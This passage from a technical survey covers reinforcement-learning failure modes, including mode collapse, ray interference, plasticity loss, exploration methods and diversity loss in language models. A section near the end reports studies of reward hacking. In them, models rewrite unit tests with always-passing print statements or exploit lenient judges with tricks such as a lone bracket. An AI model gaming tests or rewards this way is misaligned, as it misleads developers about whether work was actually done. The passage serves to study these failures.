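Later work gives further evidence that the usual advantage formula isn't necessary for collapse. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Their policy-gradient method used a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, with no value estimate. The model reached 100% training accuracy, but the variety of its paths kept falling until it produced only one for each pair of endpoints.

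With no baseline, every valid path has an advantage of 1 even once the model always succeeds, so random sampling keeps shifting the policy. An accurate value baseline would make all those advantages zero and stop this late drift. In this case, the formula that Turner and Einhorn criticise would have helped.

Wang and colleagues also trained the transformer's logits to equal action values, which is close to what ACTDE does in a table. When each step received feedback, the logits of all valid next nodes became nearly equal and the model's outputs stayed varied. When only the finished path received a reward, accuracy fell to nearly zero, because their undiscounted method gave useful and useless steps the same value.

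Even the successful version needs its logits scaled suitably. In theory, they are 1 for valid steps and 0 or −1 for most others. With 15 valid nodes at 1 and 85 invalid nodes at 0, ordinary sampling would choose a valid node only 32% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by always taking the highest logit, and varied the sampling temperature to compare accuracy with diversity.

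## How neural networks and early data deepen the commitment

A neural network shares its parameters between situations, unlike the tables and separate logits in most of the examples so far. This helps when a skill learned in one situation carries over to another. But learning one behaviour can also make another less likely, even when the agent could perform both without giving anything up.

### Two contexts and one shared parameter

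In *Ray Interference* (2019), Schaul, Borsa and colleagues reduce this problem to a bandit with two contexts and two actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking action 1 in context 1 or action 2 in context 2, and 0 otherwise. It sees which context it is in, so a policy can choose correctly every time.

The policy has one weight for each context, w₁ and w₂, and a bias b that applies in both. The logit gap in favour of the correct action is

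w₁ + b in context 1, and w₂ − b in context 2.

A success in context 1 raises both w₁ and the bias b. The higher bias also makes action 1 more likely in context 2, where it is wrong.

Schaul and colleagues measure this interference by the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. If J₁ and J₂ are the success probabilities in the two contexts, the gradients with respect to w₁, w₂ and b are

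J₁(1 − J₁) × (1, 0, 1) and J₂(1 − J₂) × (0, 1, −1).

The vectors in brackets have a dot product of −1 and each has length √2, so their similarity is −1/2 whatever the current policy is.

Write u₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and u₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). With very small exact updates, the success rates change as follows:

dJ₁/dt = u₁(2u₁ − u₂) and dJ₂/dt = u₂(2u₂ − u₁).

Context 1 therefore gets worse whenever u₂ is more than twice u₁, and context 2 gets worse whenever u₁ is more than twice u₂. Schaul and colleagues call these winner-take-all regions. When both success rates are low, one context suppresses the other if its success rate is more than about twice as high. More than half of the starting points near zero lie in such a region.

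If the policy starts with success rates of 5% in context 1 and 20% in context 2, solving the equations shows that context 2 reaches 98% at a time of about 45, while context 1 falls to 0.8%. Context 1 then takes until a time of about 160 to reach 50%, compared with about 25 without the shared bias. During the plateau before context 1 recovers, the combined success rate rises roughly 600 times more slowly than at its fastest.

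The agent eventually leaves the plateau. A policy that has solved one context and always fails in the other is at a saddle point, which attracts learning from some directions and repels it in others. The only stable endpoint is success in both contexts. Ray interference therefore makes an agent learn one thing at a time, which can take very long but isn't permanent collapse. With eight contexts, a typical simulated run first learned roughly three, then the rest one by one, with each plateau longer than the last.

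The agent recovers because the neglected context still offers reward it hasn't collected, whereas a second route in the corridor leads only to the reward it already gets.

### What removes the plateaus

The plateaus depend on both shared parameters and on-policy sampling. If each context has its own network or table entries, the gradients no longer conflict, and training on one context cannot lower the success rate in the other.

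Changing the data also works, even with the shared bias in place. On-policy sampling puts the factor J₁ into u₁, because the agent learns from the correct action only when it chooses it. Supervised learning removes this factor by showing the agent the correct action every time. In the example above, the logit gap would at first grow at 2 × 0.95 − 0.80 = 1.10 in context 1 and at 2 × 0.80 − 0.95 = 0.65 in context 2, so both contexts would improve, and context 1, the weaker one, would improve faster.

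In simulations that started with low success rates, 20% of the ordinary on-policy runs passed through a plateau where progress slowed to 0.00001 or less. Separate networks, supervised learning and training on uniformly random actions each eliminated the effect. Mixing in even 10% random actions keeps the learning signal from vanishing when the success rate is zero.

It is less clear how often this happens in large networks. Schaul and colleagues suspect it causes some plateaus in Atari games, but note that many complex tasks show none. Averaging learning curves over many runs can also hide plateaus that occur at different times.

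### Interference in language models

A language model answers many different problems with the same parameters. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, estimate how training on one answer changes the log-probability of an answer to another problem. For a small step, the change is approximately

learning rate × advantage × dot product of the two answers' gradients.

When the advantage is positive and the dot product is negative, reinforcing the first answer makes the second less likely. During RLVR on about 40,000 mathematics problems, correct answers that the original model had produced became less likely overall. Single-attempt accuracy rose, but pass@256 fell below the original model's level after about 300 steps.

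Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger drops in the likelihood of correct answers went with larger drops in pass@128. This is only weak evidence that interference between problems causes these drops, because both measures fall whenever a model becomes less likely to produce correct answers it gave before, including when it concentrates on one answer to each problem.

*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) gives a reason to expect less interference between problems as training succeeds. Advantages shrink as the policy learns to solve a problem, so updates from that problem disturb its behaviour on others less. GRPO weakens this effect by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards.

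### When sharing traps the agent permanently

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* that, in a small model, a network with too little capacity can keep an agent on a worse policy permanently. The agent chooses between branches S and E, then must reproduce the values of two active features. There are three features in total, but the network can represent only two independent directions.

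Features 1 and 2 never appear together on branch S, so an agent that always chooses S can represent both with the same direction without any loss. On branch E they appear together half the time, and the shared direction can't separate them. In one example, E returns −0.5 under this representation and S returns 0, so the agent avoids E, even though E would return 0.5 if the network adapted to it.

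Occasional exploration doesn't break this trap. With these numbers, a policy that starts by choosing E less than about 44% of the time ends up always choosing S, even if the network fits its data perfectly at every stage. Training on that data does little to make the network separate features that rarely appear together in it.

Shi and colleagues found the same dependence on early preferences in networks trained with PPO. With two dimensions, only 4 of 100 runs that started with a low preference for E ended up favouring it, compared with all 100 that started with a high preference. With 64 dimensions, every run ended up favouring E. Another remedy is to give data from E a guaranteed minimum weight in training, so the network keeps learning to handle it.

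### The primacy bias

Early data can also damage a network's ability to learn from later data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms the rest of training. They studied agents that train repeatedly on a replay buffer, a store of past experience.

One experiment used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy and a value network together, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run. The agent collected 100 data points, trained on them 100,000 times and then resumed normal training. It still hadn't recovered after collecting almost a million new data points.

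Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, so Nikishin and colleagues ran a second experiment with a milder setting of nine updates per step. That agent also performed poorly. When they gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised agent, the new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

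Their remedy is to reinitialise part or all of the network at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. On Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits the agent's experience, they reset the last of five layers every 20,000 steps. For SAC, they reset the entire network every 200,000 steps. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the reset network could train on everything in the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well made results much worse.

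The table gives the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. SPR and DrQ are two other deep reinforcement-learning methods, and the control suite is a set of simulated movement tasks.

| Method and benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari 100k | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, control suite | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, control suite | 569 | 762 |

Resets clearly improved performance on Atari, but SAC's 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 389–609 without resets and 549–753 with them. Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step, more than doubling SAC's performance at 32 updates.

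A reset restores the network's ability to learn, but it doesn't supply missing data. If the corridor agent's buffer contains only walks to the left end, a fresh network will learn to go left again.

### Overfitting or exploding values?

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment on a different task, with 1,000 data points and up to 100,000 updates. They found that learning afterwards was usually slow rather than impossible. They question whether overfitting was the cause, because the network's value estimates had grown far too large even for data it had already seen, and an overfitted network should predict those values correctly.

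Hussing and colleagues trace this to actions that don't appear in the data. When the network overestimates such an action, the TD update uses the inflated estimate to set targets for other values. Momentum in the optimiser then pushes the estimates still higher. They limited this feedback by rescaling the value network's internal features to length 1. With this change, the agent began learning immediately after the 100,000 updates, without a reset.

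Value estimates also exploded during ordinary training with many updates per step, sometimes long after training began. Early data can therefore trigger the problem, but not because it is early.

### Three ways to miss a good behaviour

The agent may never find the behaviour, like the corridor agent that always goes left. It then needs more exploration, not a better network.

An agent may also find a rewarding behaviour but be unable to learn it. Nikishin and colleagues studied an agent rewarded only for swinging a pole upright. It succeeded in about 2% of its attempts but made no progress, while an agent with network resets learned a nearly optimal policy. Berseth (2025) points out in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that a deep agent also has to compress its experience into a model. Training a fresh network on the same data is one way to identify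 a failure to learn. An improvement after a reset is less conclusive, because resets can also change which actions the agent explores.

Finally, the agent may learn the behaviour and then lose it. In one case from *ReSI-Math* (2026), which trains models on one problem at a time, retraining raised success on the target problem from 11 of 16 attempts to 16 of 16 but lowered success on a related family of problems from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. Testing earlier checkpoints reveals this kind of failure, which includes mode collapse as defined above.

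A model may still be able to do something it has almost stopped trying. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, the number game described earlier. Between steps 50 and 275, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The researchers grouped solutions by their first number and operation. For groups that the trained model rarely tried, it completed a solution in 1.8% of attempts on its own and in 21.2% when they supplied the first number and operation. The same help had produced a success rate of only 11.3% at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it now rarely started them.

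### Loss of plasticity

Researchers call a network's inability to learn from new data "loss of plasticity". In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) define a network already trained on other data as having lost plasticity if it ends up with a larger error than a freshly initialised network after both receive the same new training. Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable because the data change with the policy, and TD targets change with the value estimates.

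Klein and colleagues describe a shift from early overfitting to causes that researchers can measure inside the network, such as inactive units. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input becomes negative for every example, the unit receives no gradient and may stay inactive. In a standard test, researchers divide each unit's average activation by the average for its layer and count the unit as dormant if the result is below a small threshold.

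Growing weights are another possible cause. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that in networks with normalisation layers, doubling the weights before such a layer can leave the output unchanged but halve the gradient. Each update therefore has less effect as the weights grow, and learning can eventually stall. *AltNet* (2025) tracked the size of the weights and the number of inactive units in SAC, and found that both increased steadily, even while performance initially looked stable. Full resets brought both back down.

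Neither inactive units nor weight size fully explains the loss of plasticity. Klein and colleagues say it is unclear whether inactive units cause the loss or merely accompany it. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) adds that weight size can be misleading, because weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, also shrinks those of inactive units. A network can therefore have smaller weights because fewer of its units are active. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that most remedies still lack a theory of why plasticity disappears.

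The severity of plasticity loss also depends on the task. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that gradual changes do less damage than abrupt ones in most experiments. For *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three control tasks with added noise. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training, which supports part of the original primacy-bias account. In the hardest noisy settings, however, unstable TD learning became the main cause of failure.

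Resets are harder to use in language models trained only on fresh samples, because there is no replay buffer from which to relearn what the reset erased. Klein and colleagues describe a gentler version that mixes the current weights with random ones, for example in an 80 to 20 ratio. Too little randomness may not restore plasticity, while too much can erase what the model has learned.

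## What decides which behaviour is found first

When both ends of a corridor are three steps away, chance alone decides which end an untrained agent reaches first. In most tasks, though, some behaviours are much easier to find by chance than others.

### The discovery race

Suppose an episode reaches mode i with probability qᵢ and never reaches two modes at once, and the policy stays the same until the first reward. Mode i is first if it appears in episode 1, or in episode 2 after a failure, and so on. With S for the sum of all the q's, its chance of coming first is

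qᵢ + (1 − S)qᵢ + (1 − S)²qᵢ + … = qᵢ/S.

If one episode can reach two modes, the formula is still a good approximation when the q's are small, because few episodes then reach both.

Suppose the left end of the corridor is now six steps from the start, the right end is still three steps away, and every episode stops after six steps. Of the 64 equally likely sequences of moves, 14 reach the right end and one reaches the left, so the right end is found first with probability 14/15, or 93%. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so it would be the same even if the left end were worth a hundred times as much.

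| Setting | Reaches near end (right) | Reaches far end (left) | Near end found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent, six-step limit | 21.9% | 1.6% | 93% |
| Untrained agent, no limit | 66.7% | 33.3% | 67% |
| Agent that starts out going left 70% of the time, six-step limit | 4.4% | 11.8% | 27% |
| Episodes that start three squares further left, six-step limit | 1.6% | 21.9% | 7% |

The third row shows the effect of a starting policy, and the fourth shows the effect of a simple curriculum, which sets the situations the agent practises first. Either can reverse the order in which the agent finds the behaviours, without any change to the rewards. The remaining variation comes from the random seed. In the first row, the agent finds the far end first on about one seed in fifteen.

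Dead ends make the distance to a goal matter more. Suppose each junction of a maze has four exits and a wrong choice ends the episode. A policy choosing at random then reaches a goal behind three junctions with probability 1/64 per episode and a goal behind six with probability 1/4,096, so it finds the nearer goal first 98.5% of the time.

Small rewards and penalties along the way can also mislead the agent. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that searches for disaster survivors and loses points for damage to itself. Early exploration causes damage far more often than it finds a survivor, so the robot learns to stop exploring. Likewise, in the Atari game Pitfall, which scatters 32 positive rewards over 255 rooms and gives small penalties for many actions, standard agents learned to stand still or pace near the start. *From Optimal Policies to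 Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a related feedback loop, the hot stove effect, in which an agent avoids an option after one bad experience and so never collects the data that would correct its low estimate of that option.

When policy updates are small, a mode must collect many rewards before the policy settles on it, which makes the result less random. If one mode turns up twice as often as another, it is first to one reward 67% of the time but first to ten rewards 94% of the time, even before reinforcement widens the gap.

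### In language models, the first behaviour is usually one that was already likely

Reinforcement learning on language models starts from a pretrained model, so the q's in the race are probabilities that the model learned from text.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how much these probabilities matter. The researchers asked a one-billion-parameter model to write a story about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using particular words that the prompt didn't mention. When they rewarded several words at once, the words most closely associated with ancient forests took over fastest. They then rewarded one word per run and recorded how long each took to appear in half of the stories.

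| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Training steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The three lowest shares represent only one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the exact order of the rare words is uncertain. But "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100, and Prime Intellect conclude that any behaviour can be amplified, however rare, as long as the model sometimes produces it. At 128 stories per step, a word with a share of 0.16% would appear in about one batch in five. The model probably first produced "Tuesday" within the first few steps, with most of the run then amplifying it.

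In a run with several rewarded behaviours, a delay like this would determine which one the policy settles on. By the time "Tuesday" became common, "forgotten" would have dominated for dozens of steps.

*RL's Razor* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why the starting model matters so much. Many policies can be optimal, and under certain regularity conditions policy-gradient training converges to the one closest to the starting policy in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For right-or-wrong rewards, the closest optimal policy is the starting policy with its failures removed, so the successes keep their original relative shares, as they do under exact natural-gradient updates. This explains why a behaviour that starts with near-zero probability usually stays rare, but it doesn't predict the further drift that ordinary softmax updates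 produce.

The model family also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get Qwen 3 models to learn exploits through reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, a tendency to exploit generalised to other coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models.

One round of training can also determine how likely each behaviour is at the start of the next. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned these creatures, the trained models produced more of those outputs, and OpenAI fine-tuned new models on them.

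### Optimistic values and novelty bonuses

Designers can change the odds by making unfamiliar behaviour attractive. The simplest way in tabular Q-learning is to start every entry too high. Suppose every entry starts at 2 in the original corridor, where no true value exceeds 1, and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry. An unrewarded step lowers its entry towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. If it finds the left end first, the entry for moving left from the start eventually falls to 0.81. But the entry for moving right from the start stays at or above 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 until the agent has tried the last step to the right, so it can't settle on the left before it has also reached the right end.

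The farther away the right end is, the higher the starting value has to be. If it were six steps away, five rounds of discounting would reduce a starting value of 2 to 1.18, which still exceeds 0.81. A starting value of 1.3 would shrink to 0.77, and the agent could settle on the left without reaching the right end. Optimistic values are also hard to maintain in a neural network because of the shared parameters described earlier.

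A novelty bonus adds a temporary reward for reaching states the agent has rarely visited. In a common version, the bonus on the nth visit to a state is proportional to 1/√n, so it is a tenth as large on the hundredth visit as on the first. Once the agent has walked to the near end many times, unexplored squares elsewhere give a larger bonus.

Ecoffet and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this approach. The first, which they call detachment, occurs when an agent loses track of a promising area. For example, an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one, collecting bonuses as it goes. By chance it then enters the eastern maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers bonuses, but the agent has already used up those on the path leading there, and its network may have forgotten the route.

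The second weakness is derailment. To explore beyond a distant state, the agent first has to get back to it, but most methods keep adding random actions on the way. If each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, an agent completes a precise route of 100 steps 0.6% of the time.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore addresses both problems by storing the places it has reached and returning to them without random actions. The algorithm groups similar states into cells. In the first Atari version, two screens belonged to the same cell if they looked identical after shrinking to 11 by 8 grey pixels. The archive starts with one cell, the beginning of the game, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

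1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones.
2. It returns to that cell without exploring, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. It explores from there with random actions.
4. It adds every new cell to the archive, along with the path that led there. If it has found a better path to a known cell, it replaces the old one.

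Every cell keeps some chance of selection, so the algorithm can't permanently abandon the western maze. A second phase trains a policy to imitate the best paths under random disturbances, because a fixed list of moves fails as soon as anything changes.

In 2019, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires hundreds of precise actions between rewards. The best earlier methods averaged about 11,500. On Pitfall, where no earlier method had scored above zero without human demonstrations, Go-Explore averaged 59,494 using information about rooms and positions. Training relied on a simulator that the algorithm could reset at will, which led to a debate about whether the comparison was fair.

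Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (*First return, then explore*, 2021) extended the method to eleven difficult Atari games and beat average human scores on all of them. They also tested a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for placing an object on a particular shelf. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames, and neither did a novelty-bonus method that used the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found successful movements for all four shelves, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

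A later version trained a policy to return to a chosen cell, so it no longer needed to restore the simulator. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, again with information about rooms and positions. Sampling actions from this policy also found over four times as many new cells as taking random actions did.

A language model is easy to return to an earlier state, because supplying the first part of an answer restores that state exactly. Zhou and Li did this in their Countdown test by supplying the first number and operation of a neglected solution. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) analyses another way to change the order in which a model finds solutions to reasoning problems, which is to discard correct reasoning paths it is already likely to produce. In the paper's theoretical model, this lets training reach rarer correct paths, although it may also weaken the language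 model on other tasks.

### Finding two behaviours and keeping one

These search methods affect what the agent finds, but the final policy can still lose some of it. In the corridor, Go-Explore would store both ends because they are different cells. Two routes to the same end share their final cell, so the archive would keep only the better one. Keeping one route makes sense when the aim is a high score, but it removes alternatives before policy training begins.

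The second phase can remove more variety. In the robot task, the search found very different techniques, such as throwing the object onto the shelf or setting it down gently. Ecoffet and colleagues gave the second phase several paths from each search. But the 99% success rate measures only whether the object ended up on the shelf, not whether a policy still used more than one technique.

Optimistic values and novelty bonuses both fade as the agent gains experience. The two behaviours are then tied on reward again, and a policy-gradient agent can drift towards just one of them, as before. Keeping both requires a mechanism that still acts after they are discovered, such as an archive of separate policies.

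### When one of the behaviours exploits a flaw in the reward

Sometimes one of the rewarded behaviours isn't what the designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. A coding model may earn full marks by solving the problem or by rewriting the tests. Which of these it discovers first could determine whether it becomes useful.

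Alex Turner makes a related argument, that reward is not the optimization target. In policy-gradient training, a reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour that earned it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button when it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may learn that the button produces reward, but if it has never pressed the button itself, no update has reinforced pressing it. Turner argues that convergence theorems offer little reason to expect otherwise, because they assume that the agent tries every action.

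The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays a reply by the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is over which algorithms are included, because Turner's essay covered only methods that don't use a model of the environment. An agent that plans with such a model can assign a high value to pressing a button it has never touched, much as value iteration assigns values to unvisited squares.

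Language models are trained on text about rewards and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so the first exploit can come from existing knowledge rather than chance. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than the original essay suggested. A behaviour must be sampled to be reinforced directly, but the update affects behaviour well beyond that sample, including on other tasks, because the parameters are shared. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) models how reinforcing an exploit on one programming problem raises its probability on others, including problems where the model has never produced it.

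### Which exploit wins the race?

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, directly tested which behaviour is found first. They used GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, including a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers calculated each trick's exposure, which is how often the model produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. For example, a trick that makes up 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards in a batch of 256 answers.

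The untrained model used these tricks only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce 14 of them at different rates before reinforcement learning began. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often was the first to take hold in only six of these runs, and the trick that the model used most often was first in only two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began.

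Each winner had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then. This helps explain why the predictions were so accurate, because chance has much less influence on which behaviour reaches several hundred rewards first than on which earns the first reward.

In four further runs, the researchers planted two tricks, and the more frequent one won first even though the judge accepted the other more often. By step 300, the other trick had replaced it in three of these runs. Once one trick fills most of a group, its acceptance rate sets the group's average, so only a trick with a higher acceptance rate can still gain. This is the slow recovery of a better but rarer outcome described earlier, and here it was fast enough to happen within a normal training run.

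When developers close one loophole, the policy may learn another. Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick in each of four runs, and in three of them exposure correctly predicted which trick would replace it. Developers can also search for loopholes in advance. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that probed coding environments before reinforcement learning and found many exploits that had never appeared during training.

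Exposure is less useful for comparing separate runs. Across 325 runs on coding problems, Deng and colleagues found that a model that exploited more often at the start could take longer to reach the point where half of its answers were exploits. Models reached that point sooner with more samples per problem. They also reached it sooner when easy problems came first, possibly because this left the hard ones, where honest solutions are scarce, until the end. Repeated runs with identical settings also varied.

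### Does it matter whether the exploit or the solution comes first?

Several studies record the order in which behaviours appear. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the tests for their own code, with equal rewards for a correct solution and a successful rewrite. In the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but kept checks that their own code then failed, so the exploit earned little. They then switched to honest solutions until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

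*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a similar order in a larger coding model. Honest solutions dominated early, and the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100. Sustained exploitation began around step 164, and the pass rate fell to 12%.

In both studies, honest solutions earned rewards first, but an exploit that defeated the tests still replaced them. This doesn't contradict the corridor example, because the two behaviours didn't earn equal reward. The exploit works on almost every problem, whereas an honest solution requires the model to solve each problem separately, so the exploit earned more on average. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, one of the models kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update made the exploit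 return sooner.

A model also relearns an exploit faster than it first learned it. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already exploiting the tests and trained it for 80 steps on a reward without the flaw, which cut the exploit rate from 40% to 3%. After they restored the flawed reward, sustained exploitation returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. It may have returned faster partly because the model was still using the exploit 3% of the time.

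None of these studies isolates the effect of order. Lyu and colleagues varied the starting rates of competing exploits, but did not vary the rates of exploits relative to honest solutions. Wu and Tang varied how much reward honest solutions could earn. Beigi and colleagues had no matching run in which a fresh model first trained on the correct reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compared two starting mixtures and found that exploits took over in both cases, but exploits made up more than half of the answers at the start. The paper also notes that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the initial mixture.

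A direct test would start from copies of one model. Researchers would first reward some copies a fixed number of times for the exploit and the others the same number of times for honest solutions, then train all of them with both behaviours available. To separate the effect of order from that of a head start, they would also have to match the copies on how often they produce each behaviour before the final stage.

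## What has been measured in language models

ModeBench, the benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, labels each correct answer with its mode, so it can show directly whether a language model loses modes during training. Three of its five task families are the graph colouring, Countdown and Python tasks described earlier. In the fourth, the model solves an equation by picking a sequence of operations from a menu. In the fifth, it plans a meal by picking ingredients that together meet nutritional limits.

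### Counting solutions before and after training

D'Aliberti and colleagues trained three models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 384 problems per task and tested them on 128 others. They trained the largest, Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO and two related methods. Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives each success more weight when successes are rare. PCMD, the chance that two correct answers use different modes, fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

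Part of such a fall could arise because each average covers only the problems that have at least two correct answers at the time. A hard problem that the model has only just learned to solve may therefore enter the second average with a single mode, even though the model has lost no modes. The researchers ran a stricter test on graph colouring and meal planning, with 64 new answers per problem, and compared only problems that qualified both before and after training. PCMD fell in all 30 runs with Dr. GRPO.

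The average number of modes beyond the first among eight answers fell by 98–99% in the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and by 42–72% in the other two. The largest model also had a lower learning rate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Giving the smallest model more samples didn't help. Its average PCMD after Dr. GRPO was 0.004. Training 50% longer raised it to 0.013, and using groups of 24 answers instead of 16 raised it to 0.008. On the Python task, the model's eight answers to a problem were almost always different at the start of training and always identical by the end. On average, the repeated answer was wrong for about two thirds of the problems. Only 1.5% of the groups in training contained both right and wrong answers, so almost no group produced an update that could have corrected this.

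### Concentration in finished models

D'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven much larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Excluding the Python task, where formatting errors and refusals were common, the models solved 97% to 100% of the problems within eight attempts. Their average PCMD was only 0.14 to 0.32, or 1.17 to 1.47 effective modes. One model with fewer than two billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57 but solved only 27% of its problems.

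Sampling many more answers recovered few of the missing modes. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol for 512 answers to each of 32 problems per task, at three levels of difficulty. Each range below spans the averages for the three levels.

| Task | Known modes per problem | Modes found in 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | about 6 at the easiest level | 1.7–2.6 |
| Algebra | at least 5 | 1.0–1.9 |
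| Python | 222–355 | 1.3–3.8 |
| Meal planning | 16–17 | 4.9–6.9 |

The models don't all settle on the same answers. For all 21 possible pairs of models, four answers from each model contained more modes than eight answers from one of them did on average. Switching off explicit reasoning had opposite effects on two models, raising Grok 4.3's PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36 and lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.23 to 0.15.

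None of these results shows whether the concentration came from pretraining, fine-tuning on examples or reinforcement learning. Finding out would require comparing copies of the same model from before and after each stage.

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early report on instruction-tuned models, shows how easily mode collapse can be blamed on the wrong training stage. It compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, with its base model, davinci. Asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model almost always replied that there was no one answer, often giving individual words a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it chose 97 far more often than any other number, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, choosing 42 slightly more often. When part of an answer was changed, the tuned model usually returned to nearly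 the same ending.

Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, didn't restore the variety. A temperature of 1.4 changed little, and 1.9 soon produced nonsense. D'Aliberti and colleagues found something similar in their smallest model after training it with Dr. GRPO. Its PCMD stayed at or below 0.021 at temperatures up to 2 on every task where they could measure it.

The original post attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from rewards based on people's judgements. The author later learned that OpenAI had probably trained text-davinci-002 by another method, using the same human feedback data. The observations still stand, but they aren't evidence about reinforcement learning. Conjecture also describes a clearer RLHF case, an OpenAI summarisation model that researchers had trained too hard against a learned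 reward. Its summaries followed one template and repeated the same misspellings. Both reinforcement learning and other kinds of training can therefore produce this pattern.

### Better at one attempt, worse at many

Much more of the evidence is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Many studies find that RLVR raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's level.

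Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls only when they are averaged over several problems, because on a single problem a higher chance of success per attempt also means a higher chance over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, so its average pass@1 is 10% and its average pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it on the second to 0.01%, average pass@1 rises to 30% while average pass@256 falls to about 51%.

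In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of similar problems, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. On the harder OlympiadBench, a simpler policy-gradient method lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%.

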